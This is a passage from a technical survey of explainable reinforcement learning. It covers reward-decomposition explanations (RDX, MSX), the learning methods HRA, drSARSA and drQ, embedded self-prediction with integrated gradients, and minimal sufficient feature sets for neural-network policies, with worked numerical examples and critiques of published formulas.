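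The drawback is that an MSX compares the chosen action with only one alternative at a time. The course-advising system has 21 pairs of electives, so a student who wanted the reasons for preferring the recommended pair to every other would need 20 explanations. Comparing the recommendation with the runner-up shows that it also beats everything ranked lower, but the reasons need not be the same. Suppose the robot has another alternative worth 85 for the goal and −40 for energy, again 45 in total. The robot's action is now 5 behind on the goal and 20 ahead on energy, so energy becomes the critical advantage and the goal becomes the critical disadvantage, the reverse of the first comparison. The same two-term MSE covers both alternatives, because it depends only on their totals.

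Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022), in *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, show all the actions in one chart. For each component, they subtract the lowest value from every action's value. The robot's chosen action then scores 20 on the goal and 20 on energy, while one alternative scores 0 and 25 and the other scores 25 and 0. An operator can see that the chosen action is second on both components and best overall. The subtraction lowers every action's total by the same amount, so the ranking and the difference between any two actions stay the same. But the chart grows with the number of actions and components, and it does not identify the critical reasons.

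### When the formulas break down

The text and the formula in the 2019 paper give different results for an action that is better in every respect. According to the text, both parts of the MSX are then empty, which indicates that the agent expects the action to dominate its rival. But the formula requires a sum strictly greater than d, which is zero in this case. An empty set sums to zero, so the formula requires one advantage. In the course-advising example, that advantage is the course requirement, with its difference of 42, whereas the MSX would be empty according to the text.

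The definition of MSX⁻ has a worse problem when there are no disadvantages. With one member in MSX⁺, v is zero, so MSX⁻ must contain disadvantages that add up to more than zero. No set qualifies, not even the empty one. Relaxing the inequality to "at least" would make MSX⁺ empty, as the text says, but computing v would then require the smallest member of an empty set. A program should check for disadvantages first and, if it finds none, report that the action is better on every component. This is also more informative than reporting a single advantage, which would leave a reader wondering what the action is worse at.

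A rarer failure occurs when v equals d. If the drone's disadvantages totaled exactly 40, delivery would only match them, so the positive part would still need time and v would still be 40. All the disadvantages together would not exceed 40, so again no negative part would exist. Here "at least v" is the better condition, because the remaining advantages do not outweigh disadvantages that equal them. Learned values are seldom exactly equal, but small whole-number rewards and rounded values can be.

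An MSX exists for preferring one action to another only if the preferred action's advantages outweigh its disadvantages. An MSX therefore cannot justify the worse of two actions, or either one if their values are equal. But it can explain why the agent ranks its second choice above its third, which an MSE cannot do.

Sometimes the MSX is as long as the full RDX. For example, an action might have three advantages of 10 each and disadvantages of 12 and 11. The disadvantages total 23, so it takes all three advantages to outweigh them. The threshold v is 20, which neither disadvantage exceeds alone, so the negative part needs both. The MSX therefore includes all five reasons. This tends to happen when a decision is close and no single reason is much larger than the others, which is also when a person is most likely to want help with a long list.

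### The MSX in use

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the MSX on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The reward had eight components: a crash penalty, a landing bonus, two fuel costs and four shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide learning, for instance by penalising high speed. In a state near the pad, they asked why the agent preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. They expected the crash penalty to matter most, but speed and distance from the pad dominated the MSX. They reported that this pattern generally held at other decision points, but gave no count. They concluded that the real goals of the task hardly influenced the agent's decisions.

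This conclusion would be useful to a designer, but it may go too far. Each action value assumes that the agent takes one action and then returns to its usual policy. If the lander skips one firing of the engine and can fire it a moment later, its speed changes at once, but its chance of crashing hardly changes, however large the penalty for a crash. A small difference on the crash component could therefore mean either that the agent ignores crashes or that one step rarely decides whether it crashes. Comparing the crash values themselves across safer and more dangerous states would help distinguish these two explanations.

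Later researchers have sometimes changed the calculation in ways that alter its meaning. Feit and colleagues studied a web application that adjusts itself as demand changes, for instance by weighing user satisfaction against the cost of extra cloud servers. They suggest using the MSX to handle many actions and components, but their method adds up the chosen action's component values until the sum exceeds the best alternative's total value. It uses values where the MSX uses differences, and it lacks the MSE's worst-case floor. Suppose an action scores 50 for satisfaction and −30 for servers, while a rival is worth 40 in total. Satisfaction alone passes the test because 50 exceeds 40, even though the action is worth only 20 in total.

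*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) computes minimal sufficient explanations (MSXs) for agents that set the data rates of augmented-reality, virtual-reality and cloud-gaming streams on a simulated 5G network. The reward had three components: short delays, a high share of data packets delivered and a high data rate. At some distances from the base station, the positive part of the MSX contained only packet delivery. The negative part was always empty, which the team took to mean that every agent estimated its chosen rate to be better in all respects than a higher or lower one.

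Their published formula guarantees that result. Data rates can take many values, so the team sensibly replaced the single rival with the average of all the higher settings, or of all the lower ones. But the formula compares that average with the highest value the component has for any setting, instead of its value for the chosen setting. The highest value cannot be below the average, so no difference can be negative and the agents cannot show any disadvantages. With d at zero, the strict inequality then returns only the largest advantage. Packet delivery appeared alone because it had the largest difference, which does not show that the other components were unimportant. Using the component values for the chosen setting would repair the measure.

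The study also shows how the empty set can cause confusion. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues read an empty positive part as a sign that all components are equally important, whereas Juozapaitis and colleagues read it as part of a sign of dominance. These claims differ because an action can dominate its rival by 50 on one component and 1 on another.

*Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, still presents the RDX and MSX as two metrics for explaining a choice between a pair of actions. Showing component values without selecting among them is also common. Saulières lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other methods, and some of these works only display the values.

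Newer methods give readers even more to examine. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits each component of an action's value over time, as does *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain an agent's behaviour. Five components over 20 future steps would give 100 differences for one pair of actions. These differences still add up to the lead, so the MSX procedure would work on them unchanged. It might report that the drone flies straight across because of the delivery reward it expects in the next three steps. Neither the RDX nor the original MSX can show that timing.

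## Where the terms and their values come from

An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate the component values from experience, and a small error in them can change an explanation without changing the agent's choice. If the drone estimated the crash penalty on the straight route at −42 instead of −45, the disadvantages would total 39, and the delivery advantage of 40 would outweigh them by itself. The MSX would no longer include the shorter flight, although the drone would still fly straight across.

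### One update rule, three choices of next action

After each step, the agent moves its estimate for each component c towards the reward it has just received plus the estimated value of continuing from the new state:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The rule also needs a next action, a′. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three methods that differ only in how they choose a′: Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), a decomposed version of the standard SARSA rule (drSARSA), and decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ).

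Suppose an action leads to a fork with gold worth 10 on one path and treasure worth 15 on the other, and either ends the episode. Without discounting, the methods give that action these values:

| Method | Next action a′ | Gold | Treasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best for component c alone: arg max_a Q_c(s′, a) | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| drSARSA | The one the agent takes next while exploring (here, a random path one time in ten) | 0.5 | 14.25 | 14.75 |
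| drQ | The best for all components together: arg max_a Σ_k Q_k(s′, a) | 0 | 15 | 15 |

HRA's value for gold is correct only if the agent takes the gold path, and its value for treasure is correct only if the agent takes the treasure path. The agent cannot take both, so it can never earn the total of 25. If a different action earned 18 directly, an HRA agent would reject it, go to the fork and collect 15. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that HRA generally overestimates values and that its policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training. Even when the policy is good, the explanation can still be wrong. For example, this agent takes the treasure, but its values include 10 for gold it will never collect.

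Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues introduced HRA in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to speed up learning, not to explain actions. Their agent achieved above-human scores at the video game Ms. Pac-Man, but they acknowledged that following the summed values generally does not produce the best policy. They also tried learning each component's value for an agent that moves at random, which worked better than HRA's usual rule in a fruit-collecting task. Those values add up to the correct total for random movement, but an explanation needs values that add up to the correct total for the policy the agent follows.

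drSARSA comes closer. During training, an agent takes some random actions to discover what they lead to, and drSARSA learns correct values for this exploring policy. Developers usually turn exploration off afterwards. The trained agent then never takes the gold path, yet its explanation still includes 0.5 for gold. Beside a cliff with a penalty of 10, an agent that chooses among four directions at random one time in ten has a 1-in-40 chance of stepping off at each step. Its values would include a penalty of 0.25 per step for a risk it no longer runs, and participants in one user study noticed artefacts of this kind. Reducing exploration during training is not a solution, because the agent has to try inferior actions to learn what they are worth, and an explanation compares the chosen action with exactly those.

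### What the theorem for drQ guarantees

drQ adapts an algorithm that Kok and Vlassis published in 2004 for teams of cooperating agents, with reward components in place of the agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each estimate Q_c(s, a) converges, with probability 1, to the component's true value when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the optimal policy afterwards. This holds for every action, including those the agent rejects, so both sides of an RDX become accurate. The theorem has two conditions. The agent must update every combination of state and action infinitely often, and the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. In other words, the rates must shrink slowly enough for the estimates to reach the right values and fast enough for random fluctuations to die out.

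Adding drQ's updates over all the components gives the ordinary Q-learning update, which was already proven to converge. Convergence was harder to prove for the individual components. The existing proofs rely on updates that bring the estimates closer, on average, to one fixed answer. Early in training, a single component has no fixed answer, because its target depends on which action currently looks best overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that each component does have a fixed answer after a finite number of updates. By then the overall values identify the best actions, so each component only has to learn the value of a fixed policy.

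If the gold were also worth 15, both paths would be optimal, and the correct values could be 15 for gold and 0 for treasure or the reverse. The total would converge to 15, but the components could keep switching unless the agent always broke the tie in the same way. The theorem covers only agents that store a separate number for each state and action. Larger problems need neural networks. Juozapaitis and colleagues offer a version of drQ for these networks, but it has no guarantee, so its values need checking.

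### Checking the values

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the learned values in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. At each point in training, they computed the exact component values of the agent's current policy and measured the average error in the learned ones. The errors of drQ and drSARSA fell to nearly zero, and both agents learned the optimal route. HRA's error stayed large and its agent failed. The test confirms the fault in HRA but gives no reason to prefer drQ to drSARSA, as the two had qualitatively identical values in the cell the researchers examined.

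That cell was directly below a treasure. The HRA agent could have moved up to collect it, but moved right into the wall and stayed there until the episode ended. It did this because its component values included extra gold for every action except taking the treasure, which would end the episode. At the discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step reduces the value of a 15-point treasure by only 0.15, so any expected gold worth more than that makes waiting look better. The same calculation applies at every step, so the agent never collects the treasure or the gold.

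HRA also failed in Lunar Lander, where its policy got steadily worse with training. The agent crashed by toppling over or flying out of the frame. In one state before a crash, it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine, and the RDX showed that this preference came from lower penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the agent crashed because a short episode avoids these penalties. HRA's update rule may also contribute. It computes the crash value as if every later action will serve only to prevent a crash, and the fuel value as if the engines will stay off, so doing nothing can score well on both.

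HRA estimated a hugely positive value for the speed component, which is impossible because that component can only give penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights. Its adaptive step sizes produced small positive values early in training, and these grew because the updates used them in their own targets. The error would have been hard to notice without the components, since a total value can be positive.

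*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder version of the same problem. Its method, SAC-D, learns component values for the agent's current policy when actions are continuous quantities such as engine thrust. Once the agent had learned to land in Lunar Lander, the value of the crash component stayed near zero and was sometimes positive. Forcing it to be negative did not improve the landings but made the predictions easier to interpret.

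They also compared predictions with the rewards the agent later received. The predictions for the landing bonus were wrong just after touchdown, because the simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus and the agent's inputs don't change in the meantime. Adding an input for the time since the lander stopped moving improved these predictions. The comparison doesn't require an exact solution, so it works in environments much larger than CliffWorld. But ordinary episodes test only the actions the agent takes, so checking the rejected action in an RDX would mean starting a simulation with that action.

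The Lunar Lander agents whose decisions were dominated by shaping rewards had been trained with drQ and drSARSA, and they landed safely. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a measure they call influence, which estimates how far the agent's action would shift without one component. The shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training, while the crash penalty's influence started high and then fell. They took this as a sign of possible overreliance on shaping. But because the component values are summed, a component's influence depends only on how steeply its value changes around the chosen action. A crash penalty that is almost the same for all nearby actions has little influence, however large it is. Low influence therefore has the same two possible explanations as a small difference in an RDX.

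### The same behaviour, divided differently

Even with accurate values, splitting a component can change an MSX, just as merging two can. The drone has advantages of 40, 15 and 5 against a total disadvantage of 42, so two reasons, delivery and time, are enough. Suppose the designer splits the delivery reward into one component for arrival and another for an undamaged parcel, each with an advantage of 20. Together they still contribute only 40, so the explanation now needs time as a third reason. The drone's behaviour and total values haven't changed, so the number of reasons in an MSX is a poor measure of how complicated a decision was.

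Van Seijen and colleagues note that a reward has infinitely many decompositions, and some of them are absurd. A designer could add a quantity to one component and subtract it from another without changing the total. If this raised the delivery advantage from 40 to 90 and the noise disadvantage from 1 to 51, the MSX would list noise as a critical disadvantage, ahead of the risk of a crash.

Changing the reward can also change the explanation without changing the best policy. If the delivery reward rose by a tenth, the delivery advantage would be 44, enough to outweigh the disadvantages without the time advantage. The drone would still fly straight across, but the explanation would contain one critical reason instead of two.

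Potential-based shaping is a way of adding rewards that provably preserves the best policy. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as its closeness to the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. The potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels when it leaves, so only the starting potential remains. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* states the result, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, as *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) gives it:

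Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so an exact shaping component contributes nothing to an RDX. The large differences in Lunar Lander therefore mean either that the simulator's shaping rewards were not potential-based or that the learned values were inaccurate. In tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every final state, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) repeats. If a landing pad kept a positive potential, actions that reached it sooner would earn more, and shaping would give the agent a reason to prefer them.

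The MSE has no such protection, because it counts omitted terms at their lowest possible values. In the earlier ten-step example, reaching the goal guaranteed the robot a value of at least 30, enough to beat the runner-up's 20. Suppose a shaping component sums to zero for every action but can be as low as −2 at any step. Leaving it out lowers the guaranteed value by 20, to 10, so the MSE needs a second term.

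Shaping also makes the rewards themselves harder to read. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) added distance-based shaping to a grid where only the goal had a reward, and this obscured the goal. Their program, which searches for the potential that makes the reward simplest, recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from simulated preference comparisons remained noisy in the same grid, which suggests they were not simply shaped versions of the true reward.

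### Finding the components automatically

Many agents train on a single reward with no named parts. If the reward's code is available, a language model can split it into named parts. *TalkToAgent* has one model rewrite the reward code into components, a second check the result and a third help fix errors. It then simulates an already trained agent to find what each component contributes, so the agent doesn't need retraining. The test problem was four connected water tanks, with a reward that combined errors in two water levels with a penalty for abrupt changes to the pumps. The team tested code generation quantitatively for alternative control policies, not for rewritten rewards, and judged the explanations only qualitatively. A program could at least check that the new reward components add up to the original at every step. Where no simulator is available, the method of Ruggeri and colleagues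 can learn from experience what outcomes to expect from the best action and its alternatives.

Without the code, an algorithm has to infer the components from the total. The total alone does not rule out absurd divisions, so researchers have added requirements. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) looks for parts that an agent can collect separately. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that learns two or three parts in Atari video games. It outperformed Rainbow, a standard learning method, on the games tested, but better scores are not evidence of better explanations. A person still has to work out what each unnamed part means.

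Tying each part to particular features of the state helps with this. *RD²* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) requires each part of the reward to depend on as few features as possible, including some that the other parts don't use. This rules out splitting the reward into two equal halves, since both would depend on all the same features. In a small game, the agent gained 2 for finding treasure and lost 2 for hitting a monster, so the total was zero both when it did neither and when it did both. Trained only on totals, RD² distinguished these cases, predicting 1.92 and −1.84 when both events happened and values near zero when neither did. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that the method is "dynamics-blind" because it ignores how the environment changes from one state to the next.

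Causal state distillation, which Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, builds on this approach. Component values don't show which parts of the state they depend on, so for each reward component the method learns a mask that hides most of the game screen. The visible part should be enough to predict the component, as small as possible, and different from the parts that other masks reveal. In Gopher, a game about protecting carrots, a standard highlighting method linked the value of filling holes to the scoreboard, which displays rewards but doesn't cause them. The masks picked out the player and the gopher.

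Lu and colleagues also measured how often the agent chose the same action from the masked state as from the full one. It did so 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, so the visible parts were not enough to reproduce about a third of its choices in that game. Without the requirements that masks be small and distinct, agreement in Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88%, but the masks then hid very little. They report that interdependent rewards made prediction less accurate in this game. Eating an energy pill earns a reward of 1 but also makes the ghosts edible, and each ghost is worth 5, so much of the reason for going after a pill appears under the ghost component.

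## When the components do not simply add up

Reward components add up because the designer defines the reward as their sum. But many facts about the future that an operator might want to know aren't parts of the reward, and how much one of them matters may depend on the others. Suppose a robot marks out a rectangular plot by driving east and then north, and its reward is the plot's area. One action leads to a plot 3 metres long and 2 wide, worth 6, and another to a plot 1 metre long and 4 wide, worth 4. Length and width together account for the difference, but neither has a separate value to subtract, because the value of each depends on the other.

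In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed the embedded self-prediction (ESP) model to explain preferences like this one. An ESP agent predicts the future totals of features that people chose, and a learned function turns those totals into an action value.

### Predictions inside the decision

The predictions are generalised value functions (GVFs). An ordinary action value adds up future rewards, whereas a GVF adds up any quantity that a designer can record at each step. For a list of features F, it obeys the familiar recursion:

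Q_F(s, a) = F(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q_F(s′, π(s′))

A feature that equals 1 whenever the robot is in a corridor gives the corridor's occupancy frequency. A feature that records each step's change in height gives the height the agent will gain or lose, with later changes discounted. The ESP agent computes its action value from these totals and nothing else:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

C is the combining function, and π is the agent's policy of taking the action with the highest Q. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are reward components and C adds them up. If a designer supplied the whole reward as the only feature, the agent could still learn, but the explanation would be a single number.

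In an ESP agent, the state and action affect the value only through the totals, so any difference in value must come from a difference in the totals. A separate network could predict the same totals for an ordinary agent, but two actions might then differ on a total that had no effect on the agent's choice.

In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2023) chose the opposite design. They explain controllers for computer networks, such as one that sets the picture quality of a streamed video. Operators of these networks will not accept worse performance in return for explanations, so Patel and colleagues leave the controller unchanged, replay recorded network conditions and train a separate predictor of future picture quality, quality changes and stalling. If the predictor is accurate, an operator can use it to see what an action will lead to. It doesn't reveal errors in the controller's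 own estimates, because it is trained on actual outcomes rather than on those estimates.

Such errors can be the real reason for a choice. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experiences. It overestimated the chance of going bust and stopped taking cards too early. A simulation of its play would show the true chance, so it would not explain the agent's caution. Yau and colleagues also show that action values alone cannot, in general, reveal which future an agent expects, since two different routes can have the same total. They therefore record occupancy frequencies during training, using the same updates as the action values. This record is consistent with the values, but the agent doesn't use it to choose actions, whereas an ESP agent does use its predictions to choose.

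### Dividing up a value that is not a sum

To explain why an agent prefers action a to action b, Lin and colleagues weight each feature so that the weighted differences between the two actions' totals add up to the difference in their values. If C is linear, the weights are its coefficients. Otherwise, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method to measure how much each input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. The method compares the input with a neutral baseline, such as a black image, but Lin and colleagues use the rejected action instead.

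Let X_a and X_b be the predicted totals for the two actions, and let α run from 0 to 1 along the straight line between them:

x(α) = X_b + α(X_a − X_b)

By the chain rule, the value changes along this line at the rate

dC/dα = Σ (∂C/∂x_i) Δ_i, where Δ_i = X_a,i − X_b,i

The differences Δ_i are constant, so integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ θ_i Δ_i, where θ_i = ∫₀¹ (∂C/∂x_i) dα

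Each weight θ_i is the average sensitivity of the value to feature i along the line. For the plot, C is length times width, and the line runs from (1, 4) to (3, 2), so the length is 1 + 2α and the width is 4 − 2α. An extra metre of length adds an area equal to the width, which averages 3. An extra metre of width adds an area equal to the length, which averages 2.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
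|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | 1 | +2 | 3 | +6 |
| Width | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| **Area** | **6** | **4** | **+2** | | **+2** |

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the difference in value, and treat a sound explanation as a certificate of the agent's preference. This is a weak test because weights of 1 and 0, which give contributions of 2 and 0, also pass it, and they suggest that width is irrelevant.

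The straight line rules out those weights, but it is only one possible path. Someone could first lengthen the rejected plot at its full width of 4 and then narrow it, which would give contributions of +8 for length and −6 for width. Narrowing it first gives +4 for length and −2 for width. Both pairs add up to 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only one that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. They acknowledge that averaging over every order in which the features can be changed also meets this requirement and can give different results. If the value is the smaller of two features, which rise from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the straight line credits the whole increase to the first feature, while averaging credits half to each. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Later proofs that single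 out the straight line don't settle this choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also warns that common neural networks contain functions with sharp corners, where the gradient may not exist.

The weights also depend on the rejected action. If the rejected plot is 1 metre by 1 metre, the weight on length falls from 3 to 1.5. An operator therefore can't treat a weight as a fixed value per metre and apply it to the next comparison.

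### What the smallest set is sufficient for

One of the agents that Lin and colleagues trained has 131 features, so a full list of contributions is too long to read. They shorten it by applying the rule for the positive part of the additive MSX to the contributions θ_iΔ_i, keeping the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. For the first pair of plots, length contributes 6 and width takes away 4, so the MSX is {length}.

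A different path can produce a different set. Suppose the chosen action also earns a bonus of 6, which is added to the area, and uses 3 more units of energy, which are subtracted from it. On the straight line, the advantages are 6 for length and 6 for the bonus, and the disadvantages total 7, so the MSX must include both advantages. If the path narrows the plot first, length contributes only 4 and the disadvantages total 5, so the bonus alone is enough.

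The word "sufficient" has a more serious problem. When components simply add up, the robot would still choose the same action without the advantages that the MSX omits, but this may not be true when they interact. Suppose the robot prefers a plot 3 metres by 3 to one 1 metre by 1, although the larger plot takes 3 more units of energy. Length and width contribute 4 each and energy −3, so either advantage alone qualifies as an MSX. But if the larger plot were only 1 metre wide, it would be worth 3 × 1 − 3 = 0, less than the small plot's 1, and the robot would choose the small plot. The length outweighs the extra energy only because the plot is also wide, so an operator who read "length is sufficient" as a prediction about the robot's behaviour would be wrong.

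### Learning the predictions and the preferences together

Training is circular, because the policy depends on the predictions and the predictions describe the policy. Lin and colleagues handle this with ESP-DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns action values with a neural network. As the agent explores, it stores each step's state, action, reward, features and next state, and it repeats these updates:

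1. Draw a random batch of stored steps and find the best next action, a′, according to a periodically updated copy of the networks, called the target networks.
2. Move the predicted totals towards F + γQ′_F(s′, a′), where Q′_F comes from the target networks.
3. Move the output of C towards r + βQ′(s′, a′), where β is the discount factor for rewards, without changing the network that predicts the totals.
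4. After every K updates, copy the current networks into the target networks.

As in drQ, a′ is the best action overall, so the predictions describe the policy without its random exploration. The restriction in the third step keeps the features meaningful. Without it, errors in the action value could also change the prediction network, and an output labelled "fuel use" could come to encode anything that reduced those errors.

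Lin and colleagues proved convergence for a version that uses tables instead of networks. It sorts the predicted totals into a finite number of cells and stores one action value per cell. Besides the usual conditions for Q-learning, the proof requires that a small enough change in the totals never moves them to another cell. No grid satisfies this everywhere, since the slightest change can move totals on a border into another cell, but the proof uses the condition only at the values the predictions approach.

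The other condition, Bellman sufficiency, requires features for which, whenever an exact update of the predictions puts two state-action pairs in the same cell, an exact update of their action values gives both the same value. A designer who supplied only the plot's length would violate it, because plots of 3 by 2 and 3 by 4 would share a cell but are worth 6 and 12. Under these conditions, for any chosen margin, there is a finite K for which the policy converges to the optimal one with probability 1 and the predictions come within that margin of the true totals.

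That K may be very large. The proof requires the error left after every K updates to be less than (1 − β)²/2β times the smallest gap in value between an optimal policy and a worse one, where β is the discount factor. When β is 0.99, this is about one twenty-thousandth of the gap. Whether the tables converge when K is 1 remained an open question, and the theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

### Three games

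The experiments therefore had to test whether the networks learn well in practice. Lin and colleagues used Lunar Lander, Cart Pole (in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole) and Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. In Tug of War, each player buys military units for one of two lanes every 30 seconds and tries to destroy an enemy base. The features came from variables already in the simulators: how far a variable changes, how long it stays in a safe range, and how the game ends. Lin and colleagues argue that such features are often available or worth the effort of designing, since the alternative is usually to highlight parts of an image and leave people to interpret them. In a task without obvious variables, designing features could take much more effort.

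The researchers trained each agent ten times and compared it with two ordinary DQN agents. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, all the agents performed equally well by the end of training. In Tug of War, the ESP agent with 17 features won nearly all its games against the opponent it trained with. An agent with the same network layout but no training on the features consistently failed to learn, probably because it had to pass all its information through 17 unlabelled numbers. Building in the predictions therefore did not reduce performance in these games, though the ESP agents had the advantage of extra information during training.

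Lin and colleagues also checked the predictions by simulating every action from a set of test states, including actions the agent would reject. The errors were small by the end of training. In Cart Pole they started low, because a bad agent fails quickly and its future is easy to predict, and then rose sharply as the agent improved before falling again.

Some explanations matched common sense. When the lander was falling fast and rotating clockwise, the agent preferred the main engine to the left engine, which would have worsened the rotation. The MSX for this preference contained only the prediction for landing. The MSX for preferring the main engine to doing nothing contained only velocity.

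Other explanations exposed flaws in the agent. When the cart was near the right edge of its track, the agent pushed left, and the MSX gave the cart's position as the main reason. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the situation by reversing the sign of every input, which put the cart near the left edge. The agent still pushed left, towards the edge, and the MSX now contained the angle of the pole. They concluded that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely been there in training.

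In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent had 1,500 units of currency and a large attack coming down the bottom lane. It bought one building there and lost the base. The contributions showed that the agent had predicted the benefit of a stronger defence, but the damage it expected to inflict in the top lane outweighed this benefit. The explanation locates the misjudgement but does not establish its cause. The agent had never lost to such an attack in training, which may be why it misjudged this one, and retraining it against more varied opponents could test this hypothesis.

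These are selected examples that the researchers judged using their own knowledge of the games. They left user studies to future work, so the examples don't show whether an operator would find the same flaws.

Soundness also doesn't make the predictions true. The agent with 131 features predicted negative numbers of surviving units for some actions, which is impossible. Lin and colleagues suggest forcing those outputs to be at least zero, but a wrong number that looks plausible would be harder to notice. The contributions would still add up to the agent's preference, because the agent acts on its predictions whether or not they are right. An operator who wants to know what will happen needs the simulated totals alongside the predicted ones.

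## The smallest set of state features that fixes the action

Action values and predicted totals show what an agent expects to gain from an action, but not which facts about its situation determined the choice. Suppose the hospital robot reaches the junction with a low battery and a heavy parcel, and the ramp is wet. Its policy is to take the corridor if the ramp is wet, or if the battery is low and the parcel is heavy, and to take the ramp otherwise. The wet ramp alone is enough to make the robot take the corridor, even with a full battery and a light parcel.

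A sufficient feature set is a set of state features that, held at their current values, guarantees the same action whatever values the other features take. If the policy π chooses action a in state v, a set of features E is sufficient when

for every state x: if x_i = v_i for all i in E, then π(x) = a

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) applies this definition to neural networks. Its three-input example has the same pattern of answers as the robot example. The wet ramp alone is a minimum set. The low battery and the heavy parcel together are also sufficient, since the robot would take the corridor even if the ramp were dry. Neither is sufficient alone, so the pair is subset-minimal.

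Such a set shows which features of the situation settled the action, but not what the agent gains from it. An operator who learns that the ramp is wet still doesn't know whether the robot avoids wet ramps because it might slip or because it would be slow. An RDX could show that, but not that the wet ramp was enough by itself to settle the action. Finding a sufficient feature set requires only the policy, not rewards or action values.

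The definition considers features in combination. Elizalde and colleagues broke ties by varying one feature at a time and counting how often the action changed. In this example, that method would give all three features a score of zero, because the robot would still take the corridor if only one of them changed.

The guarantee holds only at the exact current values, so a set that includes a distance reading of 0.62 guarantees nothing at 0.61. It must also cover combinations of values that may never occur. If the robot's battery were always low when its parcel was heavy, the heavy parcel would determine the action in every real situation, but the definition would still require the set to include the battery.

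### Freeing one feature at a time

With three yes-or-no features, a program can check all eight states. With many features or continuous readings it needs a verifier, a program that either finds an input meeting certain conditions or proves that none exists. The basic procedure is:

1. Fix every feature at its current value.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether any values of the free features can change the action.
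3. If they can't, leave the feature free. If they can, fix it again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for each remaining feature.

Suppose the program tries to free the robot's battery first, then the parcel, then the ramp. It can free the battery and the parcel, because the ramp is still wet. Freeing the ramp as well would allow the action to change, so the result is {ramp}. If the program starts with the ramp, it can free it, because the battery is low and the parcel is heavy. It must then keep the other two, so the result is {battery, parcel}.

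Both results are subset-minimal, as the procedure guarantees. The program keeps a feature only if freeing it would let the action change. Freeing more features later can't prevent that change, so every feature it kept is still necessary at the end. The program makes one query per feature.

A minimum set is harder to find because features, unlike the terms of an MSE, have no fixed gains that a program could sort. The battery matters only if the parcel is heavy and the ramp is dry, so no ranking of single features is guaranteed to find the smallest set. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Each query can also be slow because verifying a neural network is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

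Searching for ways to change the action often helps find the smallest sufficient set. A contrastive example is a set of features whose alteration could change the action. The robot's smallest contrastive examples are {ramp, battery} and {ramp, parcel}. A sufficient set must include at least one feature from each contrastive example, since otherwise all the features in that example would be free to vary and the action could change. The smallest set that does this is {ramp}, so it is the minimum sufficient set. Bassan and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes in their inputs, so small contrastive examples are often easy to find.

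### Explaining several steps at once

An agent's action affects what it observes next, so features fixed at one step can determine features at later steps. Suppose the robot faces the same choice twice and a wet ramp stays wet. Holding the ramp as wet at the first step determines both actions, so the explanation needs no features from the second step. Explaining each step separately would include the ramp twice.

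Bassan and colleagues define a sufficient set for a run of k steps as a choice of features at each step that forces the whole sequence of actions, given the rules for how one state can follow another. They compare four ways of finding one:

- The one-shot method joins k copies of the network into one large network and explains that. Verification time can grow exponentially with its size.
- The independent method explains each step separately and combines the results. It is fast, but it ignores the connections between steps, so the combined set may contain unnecessary features.
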